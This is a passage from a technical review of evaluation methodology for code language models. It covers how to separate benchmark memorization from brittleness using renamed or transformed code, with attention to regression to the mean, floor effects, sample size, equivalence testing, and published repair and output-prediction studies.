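Sorting tasks into easy and hard by their original score causes a similar error. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving every task in both versions. By luck, about 17% of the tasks will have at least seven successes in ten original attempts. A researcher who labels these tasks easy will see their average score fall from 74% on the original versions to 50% on the transformed ones, a false drop of 24 points. Tasks with at most three successes will show a false gain of the same size. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of results selected for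 being extreme to be less extreme when measured again.

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found that regression to the mean exaggerated a loss in data from SkillsBench, which compares coding agents with and without packages of written guidance. There were at most three attempts per condition. They set aside one attempt per condition and used the rest to select cases where the agent scored at least 80% without the package. On the attempts used for selection, the package seemed to lower the score by 16.1 points. On those set aside, it lowered the score by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 3.1. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a similar pattern in comparisons of related models, where accuracy mostly rose on questions where it was initially low and mostly fell where it was initially high. But regression to the mean did not explain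 why the models got worse in different subjects.

Using separate attempts for selection and measurement removes the error. For example, an evaluator could use the first five attempts at each original to choose which tasks to keep, and the other five to calculate the original score. Keeping every task also removes the error, but tasks that the model never solves then pull the mean drop towards zero.

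In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) selected tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved, then retested the model on the original versions. It scored 63.3% on these and an average of 36.8% across 21 kinds of transformation, a drop of 26.5 points. If they had counted every original as solved, the drop would have been 63.2 points. Different limits on the agent in the second measurement may explain some of the gap between 100% and 63.3%, but the same limits applied to the transformed tasks.

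A useful check on the whole analysis is to run the original tasks twice and treat the second run as the transformed version. Any drop too large to be chance must come from how the tasks were selected or from some other part of the procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind, on two samples from the same model.

### Floor effects and sample size

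A model that solves few of the original tasks has little room for its score to fall. In 823 of the 1,421 combinations of agent and task that Zhang and Long analysed, every attempt without the package had failed, so performance could not drop. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 16.7% on the original tasks and that one transformation reduced this to zero. This was the largest drop possible for Claude Sonnet 5, but it was still fewer points than GPT-5.6 Sol lost on average.

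A floor effect can hide memorization. If a model solves only 4% of a benchmark, no transformation can produce a five-point drop, even if every success came from memory. Floor effects also distort comparisons between old and new tasks. If the new tasks are harder, their drop may be smaller only because their original score was lower. Matching the two groups on original success reduces this problem, provided that the matching uses separate attempts from those used to measure the drop.

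Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a difference between two models, and it also works for two versions of a task. With k attempts at the original and k at the transformed versions, it is:

n = 7.85 × (v + s_o/k + s_t/k) / δ²

Here δ is the drop to detect, written as a fraction, and v is the variance of the true drop across tasks. The terms s_o and s_t are the average variances of a single attempt at the original and transformed tasks. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

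The next table gives the number of tasks needed to detect a five-point drop. The figures are calculated for success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes s_o and s_t each 1/6. The two standard deviations for the true drop are illustrative.

| Attempts at each | Tasks needed if true drops have a standard deviation of 15 points | Tasks needed if it is 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,118 | 1,330 |
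| 5 | 280 | 492 |
| 10 | 176 | 388 |

HumanEval has 164 tasks, which is slightly too few even in the most favourable case. Extra attempts reduce only the noise within each task, so a researcher would still need 71 or 283 tasks even with unlimited attempts.

Claims about a single task are harder to support. Zhang and Long estimate that if 18 agent configurations each made three attempts per condition on a SkillsBench task, researchers could reliably detect a loss on that task only if it exceeded about 24 points. Ten attempts per condition would lower this threshold to about 13 points.

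### Why "not significant" does not mean "equivalent"

If the interval for a drop includes zero, the researcher has shown neither that the transformation lowers performance nor that performance stayed the same. The eight-task example above gave an interval from −3 to 25 points, which is compatible with no drop and with a very large one.

To show equivalence, a researcher first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter. The standard method is two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis is that D is −m or lower in the first test, and that D is m or higher in the second. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the researcher concludes that the difference is within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies between −m and m.

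With a margin of five points, some constructed 90% intervals would mean the following:

- **−1 to 9:** The result is inconclusive, since zero and drops above five points both remain plausible.
- **−2 to 3:** The two versions are equivalent within the margin.
- **1 to 4:** There is a drop, but it is too small to matter.
- **6 to 14:** The drop is larger than the margin.

*NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, shows that a difference can be detectable but small. Paired tests found differences between the languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, which is within the 10-point margin.

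The margin should be justified and set before anyone sees the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of five points because the groups of models it compares differ by 30 to 48 points. Five points would be too wide for a benchmark whose leading models are two points apart. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the full one and found that none used a numerical margin set in advance.

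Showing equivalence also takes many tasks. If the true drops average zero with a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, and each version is attempted ten times, it takes about 192 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a five-point margin. The number of tasks needed rises without limit as the average true drop approaches the margin.

A mean drop near zero can hide large changes on individual tasks. Singh compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems and found only a 0.58-point difference in accuracy, but 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong between versions and 8.5% changed from wrong to right. In a transformation test, changes in opposite directions could mean that the new wording removed a memorized cue from some tasks and made others easier to understand. They could also be random variation between attempts, so the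 number of changes should be compared with the number between two runs on the original code.

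## How renaming affects reading, tracing and writing code

How much a drop in performance after renaming can show about memorization depends on the task. Names are part of the evidence when a model has to explain what a piece of code is for. To predict what the code returns for a given input, the model needs only the operations, which consistent renaming leaves unchanged.

Tracing `average_above` with the values 1, 5 and 9 and a threshold of 4 gives about 4.67, whatever names the variables have. The original names could even make the task harder, because a reader who trusts them will average 5 and 9 and answer 7. In a tracing task like this, a drop in accuracy after renaming can't come from lost information, but it can still come from brittleness.

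### Predicting a program's output

Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark (Still) Useful?*, tested ten models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions. The model is given a function and an input and must predict the output. Guan and colleagues renamed the variables in 785 of the functions, once with numbered names such as `var1` and once with random strings such as `QxL`. Seven models scored 1.0 to 2.8 percentage points lower after the renaming. DeepSeek V3, for example, fell from 65.8% to 63.9% with numbered names. The other three, all from the StarCoder2 family, scored 4.7 to 20.7 points lower. These three had not been trained to follow instructions, which Guan and colleagues think makes their scores more erratic.

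GPT-4o mini correctly predicted a list of numbers as the output of one function, but predicted a single integer after the parameter `lists` was renamed `var1`. The prompt still included the input, a list of three lists, so the model had the information it needed to predict the output. Guan and colleagues suggest that the original name had helped, possibly because it was in the training data. But a name like `lists` also indicates what the parameter holds, which would help even with a function the model had never seen.

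Their other transformations suggest that memory probably doesn't explain most of the losses. Writing the constant `5` as `7 - 2` lowered the ten models' scores by between 9.2 and 25.2 points, yet it changed the text less than renaming did. On BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences and gives identical texts 100, code with rewritten constants scored 70 against the original, and renamed code scored 41 to 43. If the models had been recalling familiar text, renaming should have lowered their scores more than rewriting constants did. The extra arithmetic is a simpler explanation. The choice of tasks may also have contributed, since only 455 functions had a suitable constant and scores on those were compared with scores on all 800.

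Guan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B Instruct, on CRUXEval itself. The training roughly tripled the model's score on the original benchmark but made almost no difference on versions that combined random names, rewritten constants and converted loops. Heavy transformation can therefore cancel the benefit of having seen the tasks, at least for this model. They did not repeat the experiment with renaming alone.

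Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found larger drops on more complicated code. They took 37 programs from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, and 96 from LiveCodeBench, which collects competition problems, and kept only programs with many branches. Four models made five attempts at each task with the original names and with four kinds of replacement:

- numbered names, such as `class1` and `var2`;
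- look-alike names, which are long strings of characters that are hard to tell apart;
- names from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd`;
- misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that gave the right output.

| Benchmark and model | Original | Numbered | Look-alike | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
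| ClassEval: GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| ClassEval: Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| ClassEval: DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| ClassEval: Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench: GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench: Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench: DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
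| LiveCodeBench: Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Many of these differences are too small to interpret individually. If the true drops have a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, as in the earlier sample-size table, then with five attempts per version, 37 tasks are enough to reliably detect a drop of about 14 points, and 96 tasks a drop of about 9. GPT-4o's fall from 76.6% to 70.2% is well below the detectable size, and so is Llama 4 Maverick's gain with numbered names. DeepSeek V3's fall from 90.0% to 69.3% is above it.

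Le and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that familiar names had given the models access to memorized answers. But all four kinds of replacement remove those names, and their effects differ widely. On LiveCodeBench, look-alike names lowered the four models' scores by an average of 14.1 points, and misleading names by only 3.2. Unless the misleading names made the programs easier to trace, losing the original names can't account for much more than 3.2 points. Most of the rest of the 14.1-point drop probably comes from the difficulty of telling the new names apart, which would lower scores even on tasks the models had never seen.

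### Old answers to new inputs

Le and colleagues also tested more directly for memorization. They had GPT-4o write new inputs for the same programs, chosen so that the correct outputs differed from those in the original dataset. They excluded programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a model could match the old output by chance. They counted how often each model gave the old output for a new input.

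On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick did this nine times with the original names, five times with look-alike names and three times with misleading ones. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern. DeepSeek V3 never did it on LiveCodeBench and only twice on ClassEval, both times with the original names.

Answering a new input with the old input's output is better evidence of memorization than a drop in accuracy, because general confusion would rarely lead to that particular wrong answer. It could sometimes do so if the new input closely resembled the old one and the model overlooked the difference. A control would be to give the models the *old* inputs and count how often they answered with the new outputs, which they can't have memorized.

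Le and colleagues' check also suggests that renaming doesn't always block recall, since some of the old outputs still appeared after the original names were removed. Similarly, Meeus and colleagues showed that models can retain what a function does without its exact wording.

But the counts of old outputs don't match the drops in accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick gave fewer old outputs with misleading names than with look-alike names, yet its accuracy fell by 4.7 points with misleading names and 23.8 with look-alike names. Look-alike names lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy on LiveCodeBench by 7.5 points, though it had given no old outputs there. Some memorized answers probably raised the original scores, but they don't explain most of the accuracy lost to renaming.

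### Comparing programs and inferring types

Remembering a solution helps little when the question is about a new pair of programs. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) introduces CETBench, a benchmark of such questions built from Python solutions to competition problems. The model sees two programs and must say whether they give the same output for every input. Some pairs start as identical copies, and others as different solutions to the same problem.

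Oza and colleagues then apply between one and five random transformations, such as renaming a variable, swapping two statements or converting a loop. Each transformation has a version that preserves the program's behaviour and a version that breaks it. The breaking version of renaming changes a variable's name in only some places. The problem's tests confirm whether each transformed program's behaviour was preserved.

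Accuracy drops most when an edit breaks one of the two programs. Mistral-7B scored 100% on identical programs and 0.2% after an edit broke one of them. But the edit also changed the correct answer from "equivalent" to "not equivalent", so a model that nearly always answers "equivalent" would show the same drop. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B labeled about 97% of pairs equivalent, even when the two programs solved different problems.

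Behaviour-preserving changes did much less harm. On pairs of identical programs, they lowered GPT-5.1's score from 100% to 90.5% and GPT-4o's from 100% to 97.0%. This comparison is still unfair, because a model can recognise two identical programs without understanding either. Comparing two different solutions to the same problem requires some reasoning both before and after the transformation. On 1,000 such pairs, GPT-4o fell from 73.0% to 71.8% and GPT-5.1 from 57.1% to 54.8%. Recall is very unlikely to have helped with these pairs, so brittleness or added difficulty is a more likely cause of the drops.

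Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) also found that renaming had small effects when the answer was in the code. They asked three models for the types of 317 Python variables (a number or a dictionary, for example) and chose variables whose type followed from nearby lines. They renamed only the variable in question, first with a placeholder and then with a name that suggested the wrong type. Accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 points from the original. GPT-4o-mini scored higher with misleading names (84.9%) than with the originals (82.6%), but none of the changes was statistically significant. The test was mild, since every other name stayed in place and most of the questions were easy.

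### When names are evidence

Names matter more when the model has to explain a program's purpose. Le and colleagues asked their four models to summarize ClassEval programs and had GPT-4o score the summaries against reference descriptions. After renaming, GPT-4o's own score for whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and the other three models lost between 11.0 and 19.8 points. In a class that implemented Minesweeper, GPT-4o identified the game when the code had names like `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. After renaming, it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid. That description was less useful, but the prompt no longer mentioned mines or winning.

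Scores for summaries of LiveCodeBench programs changed much less, with results ranging from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7. Competition code contains few informative names. The median variable name in LiveCodeBench was about two characters long, compared with about eight in ClassEval. This fits the view that summaries get worse because renaming removes information. With so little meaning to lose, lost meaning is also unlikely to explain the large drops in tracing LiveCodeBench programs.

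Human programmers also rely on names. In experiments that Shen and colleagues review, descriptive names helped programmers find faults in a program's logic faster, though how much depended on the task and their experience. Misleading versions of familiar cues could give them a false first impression of what the code did. These programmers had not memorized the code, so a language model could also do worse on a similar task after renaming without having memorized it. The size of the effect in people is hard to apply to models, because working faster isn't the same measure as giving more correct answers.

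Shen and colleagues used the type questions as a control for their main experiments, which tested models on matching code with descriptions, searching for code, summarizing it and completing it. Their framework, Face/Off, replaces the names in a program with similar words, numbered placeholders, or names from an unrelated program. All the larger models they used in these tasks date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may rely less on names.

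In the first task, a model judged whether a short description matched a function. GPT-4o-mini was right 88.3% of the time with the original names, 79.7% with placeholders and 67.9% with names from another function. With placeholders, all of the added errors were rejections of correct descriptions. But when the model had to choose between the correct description and the other function's, it scored 99.0% with both the original names and placeholders. The code alone contained enough information to make this choice. Some of the earlier drop may have occurred because the model became less likely to answer yes.

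When a function's names were replaced with names from another function, the model's score at choosing between descriptions of the two fell to 76.1%. GPT-3.5-turbo's score fell from 92.8% to 52.4%, little better than guessing. Losing access to memorized code could make a model's answers worse, but it wouldn't steer the model towards the description of the function that supplied the names. The models were relying on the names more than the code, so a test with misleading names measures this reliance as well as any memorization.

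Misleading names can also affect the code a model writes. Shen and colleagues gave models the first lines of HumanEval solutions, without the task descriptions, and asked them to write the rest. In one case, GPT-3.5-turbo had to finish a function that computes the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted even and odd numbers, although the line before had computed a mean.

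Placeholders had little effect on this task, lowering three models' scores by 1.6 to 4.3 points and raising DeepSeek-Coder-V2's by 3.2. Similar words hurt all four models more, lowering their scores by 3.2 to 11.8 points. HumanEval is public, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that contamination could affect their results. But both kinds of renaming remove the original names, so the loss of a memorized cue doesn't explain why similar words did worse. Neither does loss of meaning, since placeholders carry less. Shen and colleagues suggest that the new words may bring misleading associations. Face/Off chooses these words automatically, so some may have been poor substitutes. Synonyms, which tools such as CodeCocoon use to keep code natural, may therefore lower performance in their own right.

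Placeholders can also hurt a model's performance simply because the model has rarely seen them. Shen and colleagues trained three small models to summarize code, using either code with its original names or an equal mixture of original and anonymized code. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary.

| Model | Training code | Score with original names | Score with placeholders |
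|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.50 | 13.75 |
| CodeBERT | Mixed | 19.31 | 15.91 |
| CodeT5 | Original | 22.64 | 16.75 |
| CodeT5 | Mixed | 22.68 | 19.28 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original | 22.22 | 13.63 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Mixed | 21.34 | 17.81 |

The mixed training recovered between 38% and 49% of the drop caused by placeholders, and performance on code with the original names changed little. That part of the drop came from a lack of practice with such code, which better training could fix. The rest is probably due partly to the loss of information that the names had supplied and the code could not.

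### Changing the task and keeping the wording

Researchers can test for memorization without the added difficulty of new names by changing what the program has to do while keeping the task's wording close to the original. Zhang and colleagues did this with 378 short problems from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and 1,140 harder ones from BigCodeBench.

A language model changes one element of the logic in each reference solution, such as a condition or the way the data is processed, and rewrites the description to match. The function keeps its name and parameters. GPT-5 checks that the description and solution agree, and unit tests check the solution. Four programmers compared the difficulty of the tasks in each pair. They judged the difficulty similar for 91% of MBPP+ pairs and 79% of BigCodeBench pairs, and the rest were split about evenly between harder and easier.

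To calculate their Harmful Memorization Index, Zhang and colleagues first measure how similar the model's answer to each new task i is to the old solution:

S_i = (tree similarity + text similarity) / 2

Tree similarity compares the syntax trees of the model's answer and the old reference solution. Text similarity depends on how many edits would turn one into the other. Both run from 0 to 1. If S is the average of all the S_i, and A_old and A_new are the model's accuracy on the old and new tasks, the index is:

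HMI = S × max(0, 1 − A_new / A_old)

If a model solves 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the new ones, it has lost a quarter of its accuracy. If its answers have an average similarity of 0.6 to the original solutions, its index is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The index is zero if accuracy doesn't fall, however similar the answers are. Zhang and colleagues report it only for models that solve at least 10% of the original tasks and at least 50 of them, because relative losses are unstable below those thresholds.

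This design removes several alternative explanations for a drop in score. The prompt uses ordinary names and prose, so neither unfamiliar style nor missing hints should lower the model's score. The function's name and parameters stay the same, so the test script can still call it. But the task is different, and a model may fail because it missed the change or because the new logic is harder.

High similarity is also weaker evidence of memorization than it seems, because the new reference solution differs from the old one in only one element of its logic, so a correct answer will usually resemble the old solution too. A mistake unrelated to recall can therefore raise the index as much as a recalled answer. In one example from an earlier version of the work, *Memorize or Generalize?*, the original task asks for the area of a rectangle from its two sides, while the new task gives the perimeter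 and one side. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B subtracted twice the known side from the perimeter but did not halve the result. Zhang and colleagues present this as memorization, but the model was clearly attempting the new task and made a mistake in the geometry.

The results by model size also suggest that the index measures how well models adapt more than how much they have memorized. On MBPP+, the index fell from 0.072 for the smallest Qwen-2.5 Instruct model to zero for the largest, although similarity to the old solutions stayed high or rose. Several studies that Zhang and colleagues cite found that memorization increases with model size. Larger models may have memorized more of the old solutions and still write different ones when a task requires it.

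The earlier version more informatively compared the answer's similarity to the old solution with its similarity to the new one. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on original MBPP+ tasks and then tested it on rewritten versions of them. The similarities in the table are between syntax trees.

| | Before training | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original tasks | 40.7% | 62.4% |
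| Accuracy on rewritten tasks | 42.0% | 26.5% |
| Similarity of answers to old solutions | 0.133 | 0.639 |
| Similarity of answers to new solutions | 0.169 | 0.244 |

Before training, the answers to the rewritten tasks were slightly closer to the new solutions than to the old ones. After training, they were much closer to the old solutions, and accuracy had fallen. General difficulty with the new tasks would not explain this shift towards the old solutions. If a model's training data is unknown, a similar check would be to run the old unit tests on its wrong answers to the new tasks, since any answer that passes them solves the old problem.

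Even that would not show that the model had trained on the benchmark, because many programs compute the area of a rectangle from its two sides, and a model could learn the pattern from any of them.

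## Comparing the drop on familiar and unfamiliar bugs

If memory causes a drop in score, the drop should be larger on code from the model's training data than on new code. Brittleness should lower the score on both. Subtracting the drop on new code from the drop on training code gives the difference in differences, which removes the part the two groups share. Suppose renaming lowers a model's score by 12 points on bugs from its training data and by 5 points on new bugs. If brittleness affects both groups equally, it accounts for 5 of the 12 points, and memory may account for the other 7.

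Outside researchers seldom know which bugs a model saw in training, so they have to estimate. They can use a bug's age, since a model can't have trained on a fix written after its training data was collected, or they can measure how predictable the code is to the model. De Koning and colleagues did both, using bugs from real Java projects.

### Old and new bugs

Their older benchmark was Defects4J, whose bugs and fixes had been public for years before the models' training ended. The newer one was GitBug-Java, which contains bugs from January to October 2023. CodeCocoon, their transformation tool, makes nine kinds of change to the faulty function:

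- It replaces the names of functions, parameters and local variables with synonyms, which GPT-4o mini suggests from the context (three kinds).
- It turns `for` loops into `while` loops, swaps the branches of an `if` and negates its condition, and rewrites an `else if` as an `if` nested inside an `else`.
- It swaps the two sides of `==` and of comparisons such as `a > b`, and writes `i++` as `i += 1`.

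CodeCocoon makes each change wherever it can, so a function with many loops and conditions changes more than a simple one.

Seven models received prompts containing the faulty function, its documentation comment, one failing test, the resulting error message and an instruction to find the cause before suggesting a fix. Each model got ten prompts for each version of each bug. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed five patches per prompt, and the four open models proposed one. A prompt counted as a success if at least one patch passed all the project's tests. De Koning explains in a thesis on the same experiment that the software restored the function's original name in each patch before running the tests, so the new name couldn't make a correct patch fail.

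The table covers only bugs that the model repaired at least once in their original form.

| Benchmark and model | Bugs | Original | Transformed | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | 4.9 |
| Defects4J: GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | 4.0 |
| Defects4J: GPT-4o mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | 5.8 |
| Defects4J: Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | 8.3 |
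| Defects4J: Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | 16.0 |
| Defects4J: Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | 6.9 |
| Defects4J: StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 |
| GitBug-Java: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 68.1% | 68.4% | −0.3 |
| GitBug-Java: GPT-4o | 17 | 50.6% | 52.4% | −1.8 |
| GitBug-Java: GPT-4o mini | 15 | 55.3% | 46.7% | 8.7 |

All seven drops on Defects4J were statistically significant, but none of the three changes on GitBug-Java was. The results for Claude and GPT-4o seem to fit the memory explanation well, since their scores fell on old bugs and not on new ones. The result for GPT-4o mini doesn't fit, because its score fell more on the new bugs.

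Each group has too few new bugs to conclude much. Under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size table (true drops with a standard deviation of 15 points, ten attempts per version), 37 bugs are enough to reliably detect a drop of about 11 points, and 17 bugs are enough to detect a drop of about 16. Claude's drop on GitBug-Java could easily have been the same 4.9 points as on Defects4J without the experiment detecting it.

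All three models may also have trained on some of the new bugs. The paper's introduction places these bugs after the training cutoffs, but its results section gives cutoffs of October 2023 for the two OpenAI models and about November 2023 for Claude, which are late enough to overlap with some of the bugs. If the models did train on them, the comparison would understate the effect of memory.

### How much of the drop comes from selecting the bugs

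As the section on measurement showed, keeping only bugs with at least one success on the original version produces a false drop. StarCoder2 is the clearest case. Suppose its true success rate was 6.1%, its score on the transformed code, for every bug and in both versions. Among bugs with at least one success in ten attempts, the expected original score would be:

0.061 / (1 − (1 − 0.061)^10) ≈ 13.1%

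The measured original score was 13.9%, so selection alone could account for about 7.0 of the 7.8 points. This estimate relies on a simplifying assumption, since bugs differ in difficulty, but it means the StarCoder2 result is very weak evidence of any real effect.

This explanation probably accounts for at most 10 of the 16 points in Llama 3.1's drop. With ten attempts per version, the false drop is largest for bugs whose true success rate is near zero. These bugs typically stay in the analysis because of a single lucky success, which gives them an original score of 10%, so the expected false drop can't exceed 10 points, however the true rates vary. For Gemma 2 and Mistral, the published averages don't show how much of the drop is artificial.

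The thesis provides a better check for the other three models. De Koning removed a bug only if each of the three models scored 0% on both versions or 100% on both. This filter treats the two versions alike, so it can't create a false drop. On the remaining 401 Defects4J bugs, the drops were 2.5 points for GPT-4o, 3.1 for GPT-4o mini and 4.1 for Claude, all statistically significant.

If the two analyses use the same runs, as their original scores suggest, the paper's filter made its drops larger by leaving out gains on bugs that a model never repaired in their original form. For GPT-4o, a drop of 4.0 points on 349 bugs adds up to about 1,400 points, and a drop of 2.5 points on 401 bugs to about 1,000. The difference of about 400 points is the total gain on the 171 bugs that GPT-4o never repaired in their original form, or about 2.3 points per bug. The same calculation gives average gains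 of 3.2 points for Claude and 1.6 for GPT-4o mini.

On GitBug-Java, with the fairer filter and 35 bugs, GPT-4o gained 1.4 points, Claude gained 0.6 and GPT-4o mini lost 3.4. The difference in differences is 3.9 points for GPT-4o, 4.7 for Claude and −0.3 for GPT-4o mini. The GPT-4o and Claude results are in the direction memorization would produce, but with so few new bugs, all three are consistent with zero.

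De Koning and colleagues also sorted the Defects4J bugs by their original success rate. The median drop was close to zero for hard bugs (up to 30%), about 10 points for medium bugs and largest for easy bugs (70% or more), at over 20 points for Llama and Mistral. They conclude that the transformations lower success rates most on easy bugs. But they used the same attempts to sort the bugs and to calculate the original scores, so regression to the mean would produce larger drops on easy bugs even if the transformations affected all bugs equally. Regression to the mean is less likely to explain the drop on medium bugs, because luck could have moved those scores in either direction.

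Some individual results are too extreme to be luck. Claude repaired the bug Jsoup-15 in all ten attempts on the original code and in none on the transformed version. If the true success rate were the same for both, the probability of this result would be at most about one in a million. The transformation may have removed a cue to a memorized fix, or it may have made the function harder to understand. On another bug, Claude's score rose by 80 points after transformation. Extreme drops also occurred on the newer benchmark, GitBug-Java, where GPT-4o mini fell from 100% to 30% on one bug.

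### Likelihood as a sign of familiarity

Comparing two benchmarks gives each bug one of two labels, old or new. Negative log-likelihood gives a finer measure. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the negative log-likelihood of token x_i is:

NLL(x_i) = −log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

A token the model gave a 90% probability has a value of 0.11, and one it gave a 10% probability has a value of 2.30. A low average over a file means the model could predict most of the text, as you would expect if it had trained on that text repeatedly. The calculation needs the model's token probabilities, which the developers of GPT-4o and Claude don't make available for this purpose.

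Most of the likelihood evidence about repair benchmarks comes from *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024). They calculated the average negative log-likelihood for files from several benchmarks and for a sample of files from Java projects that appeared on GitHub in 2024. The clearest case was CodeGen-multi, an older model with 6 billion parameters, which averaged 0.15 on Defects4J, 0.58 on GitBug-Java and 0.85 on the 2024 projects. It predicted five tokens in a row correctly 82% of the time on Defects4J and 48% of the time on the 2024 projects. Given the first part of one corrected function, it reproduced the following lines exactly, including the programmers' comments.

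Ramos and colleagues also looked for the benchmarks' repositories in The Stack, a public collection of training code. They found 80% of the Defects4J repositories in all three versions they checked, but also between 39% and 61% of the GitBug-Java repositories. A repository may have entered The Stack before the bug was fixed, so its presence doesn't prove that the fix was included.

Their results include the four open models in De Koning and colleagues' experiment, so familiarity can be compared with the size of the drop. Different model families divide text into tokens differently, so their values aren't comparable, but the ratio of one model's values on two benchmarks is more informative.

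| Model | NLL on Defects4J | NLL on GitBug-Java | Ratio | Drop on Defects4J (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.56 | 1.47 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.16 | 16.0 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1.14 | 7.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.05 | 6.9 |

Gemma was the most familiar with Defects4J relative to the newer benchmark, yet Llama's drop was nearly twice as large. Ramos and colleagues single out the Llama 3.1 family for its limited signs of memorization, so its large drop is more likely to come mainly from brittleness. But four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the repair experiment used instruction-tuned versions of them.

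De Koning and colleagues tested whether each model's drop on Defects4J was larger for bugs in files it found more predictable. They divided the bugs into five groups by negative log-likelihood, and for all four open models, the average drop was largest in the most familiar group. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between familiarity and the drop. This measure compares two rankings and equals 1 if they match exactly, so a positive value here means that the drop tends to be larger in more familiar files.

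| Model | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.047 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.22 | 0.049 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.40 | 0.080 |

These correlations cover only the more familiar half of the bugs. In the less familiar half, the drops grew again for Gemma, Mistral and StarCoder2. De Koning and colleagues suggest that memory causes the drops at the familiar end of the range and uncertainty about unfamiliar code causes them at the other. This is plausible, but a correlation over the half where the trend runs in the predicted direction is weaker evidence than one over the whole range. In the thesis, de Koning plotted how the average drop changed as he added less familiar bugs, and described it as relatively stable for Llama and Mistral. Only Gemma's average drop shrank gradually, and Gemma also has the firmest correlation.

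The bug selection may have contributed to the second rise. If models repair bugs in unfamiliar code less often, those bugs have lower true success rates, and the false drop is larger when the true rate is low. The same error would make the drops in familiar code look comparatively small, so it probably didn't cause the correlation in the familiar half.

Other differences between the files could have caused the gap between familiar and unfamiliar bugs. Many of Gemma's most familiar bugs came from Lang and Math, two old and popular libraries, and the drops there were large. Gemma may have memorized these libraries, but they may also contain more of the loops and conditions that CodeCocoon changes. Repetitive code also has a low negative log-likelihood, even if the model has never seen it. Ramos and colleagues point out that a fix usually changes only a few lines, so a model trained on the faulty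 file alone would predict the corrected file almost as well. A fairer comparison would match bugs by project, number of changes and success on the original code.

De Koning and colleagues suggest that evaluators could save effort by transforming only the most familiar 20 to 25% of a benchmark. This would be enough to find large drops, but it would leave out the unfamiliar bugs, and without them evaluators can't estimate how much of the drop comes from brittleness. The paper gives likelihood results only for the open models and GitBug-Java results only for the closed ones, so the two kinds of evidence can't be checked against each other for any model.

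### The role of nested conditions

Since CodeCocoon made all its changes together, De Koning and colleagues had to estimate the effect of each one from how often it occurred in each bug. They used a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to see how often an equally strong relationship arises by chance. Nesting an `else if` had the most consistent effect and was associated with lower scores for Claude and GPT-4o, both alone and in combination with other changes.

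The effects were small, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen transformed result beats an original one, where 0.5 means no difference. For nested conditions, this probability was 0.41 for Claude and 0.44 for GPT-4o. Claude's figure was also 0.41 when nesting was combined with new function or parameter names. In the results, renaming matters for Claude only where nesting is also present, although the paper's conclusion singles out renaming as harmful to Claude. Renaming variables alone affected only Gemma, with a figure of 0.31. Nearly all the changes seemed to hurt Llama, so the test did not identify a particular one as responsible for its drop.

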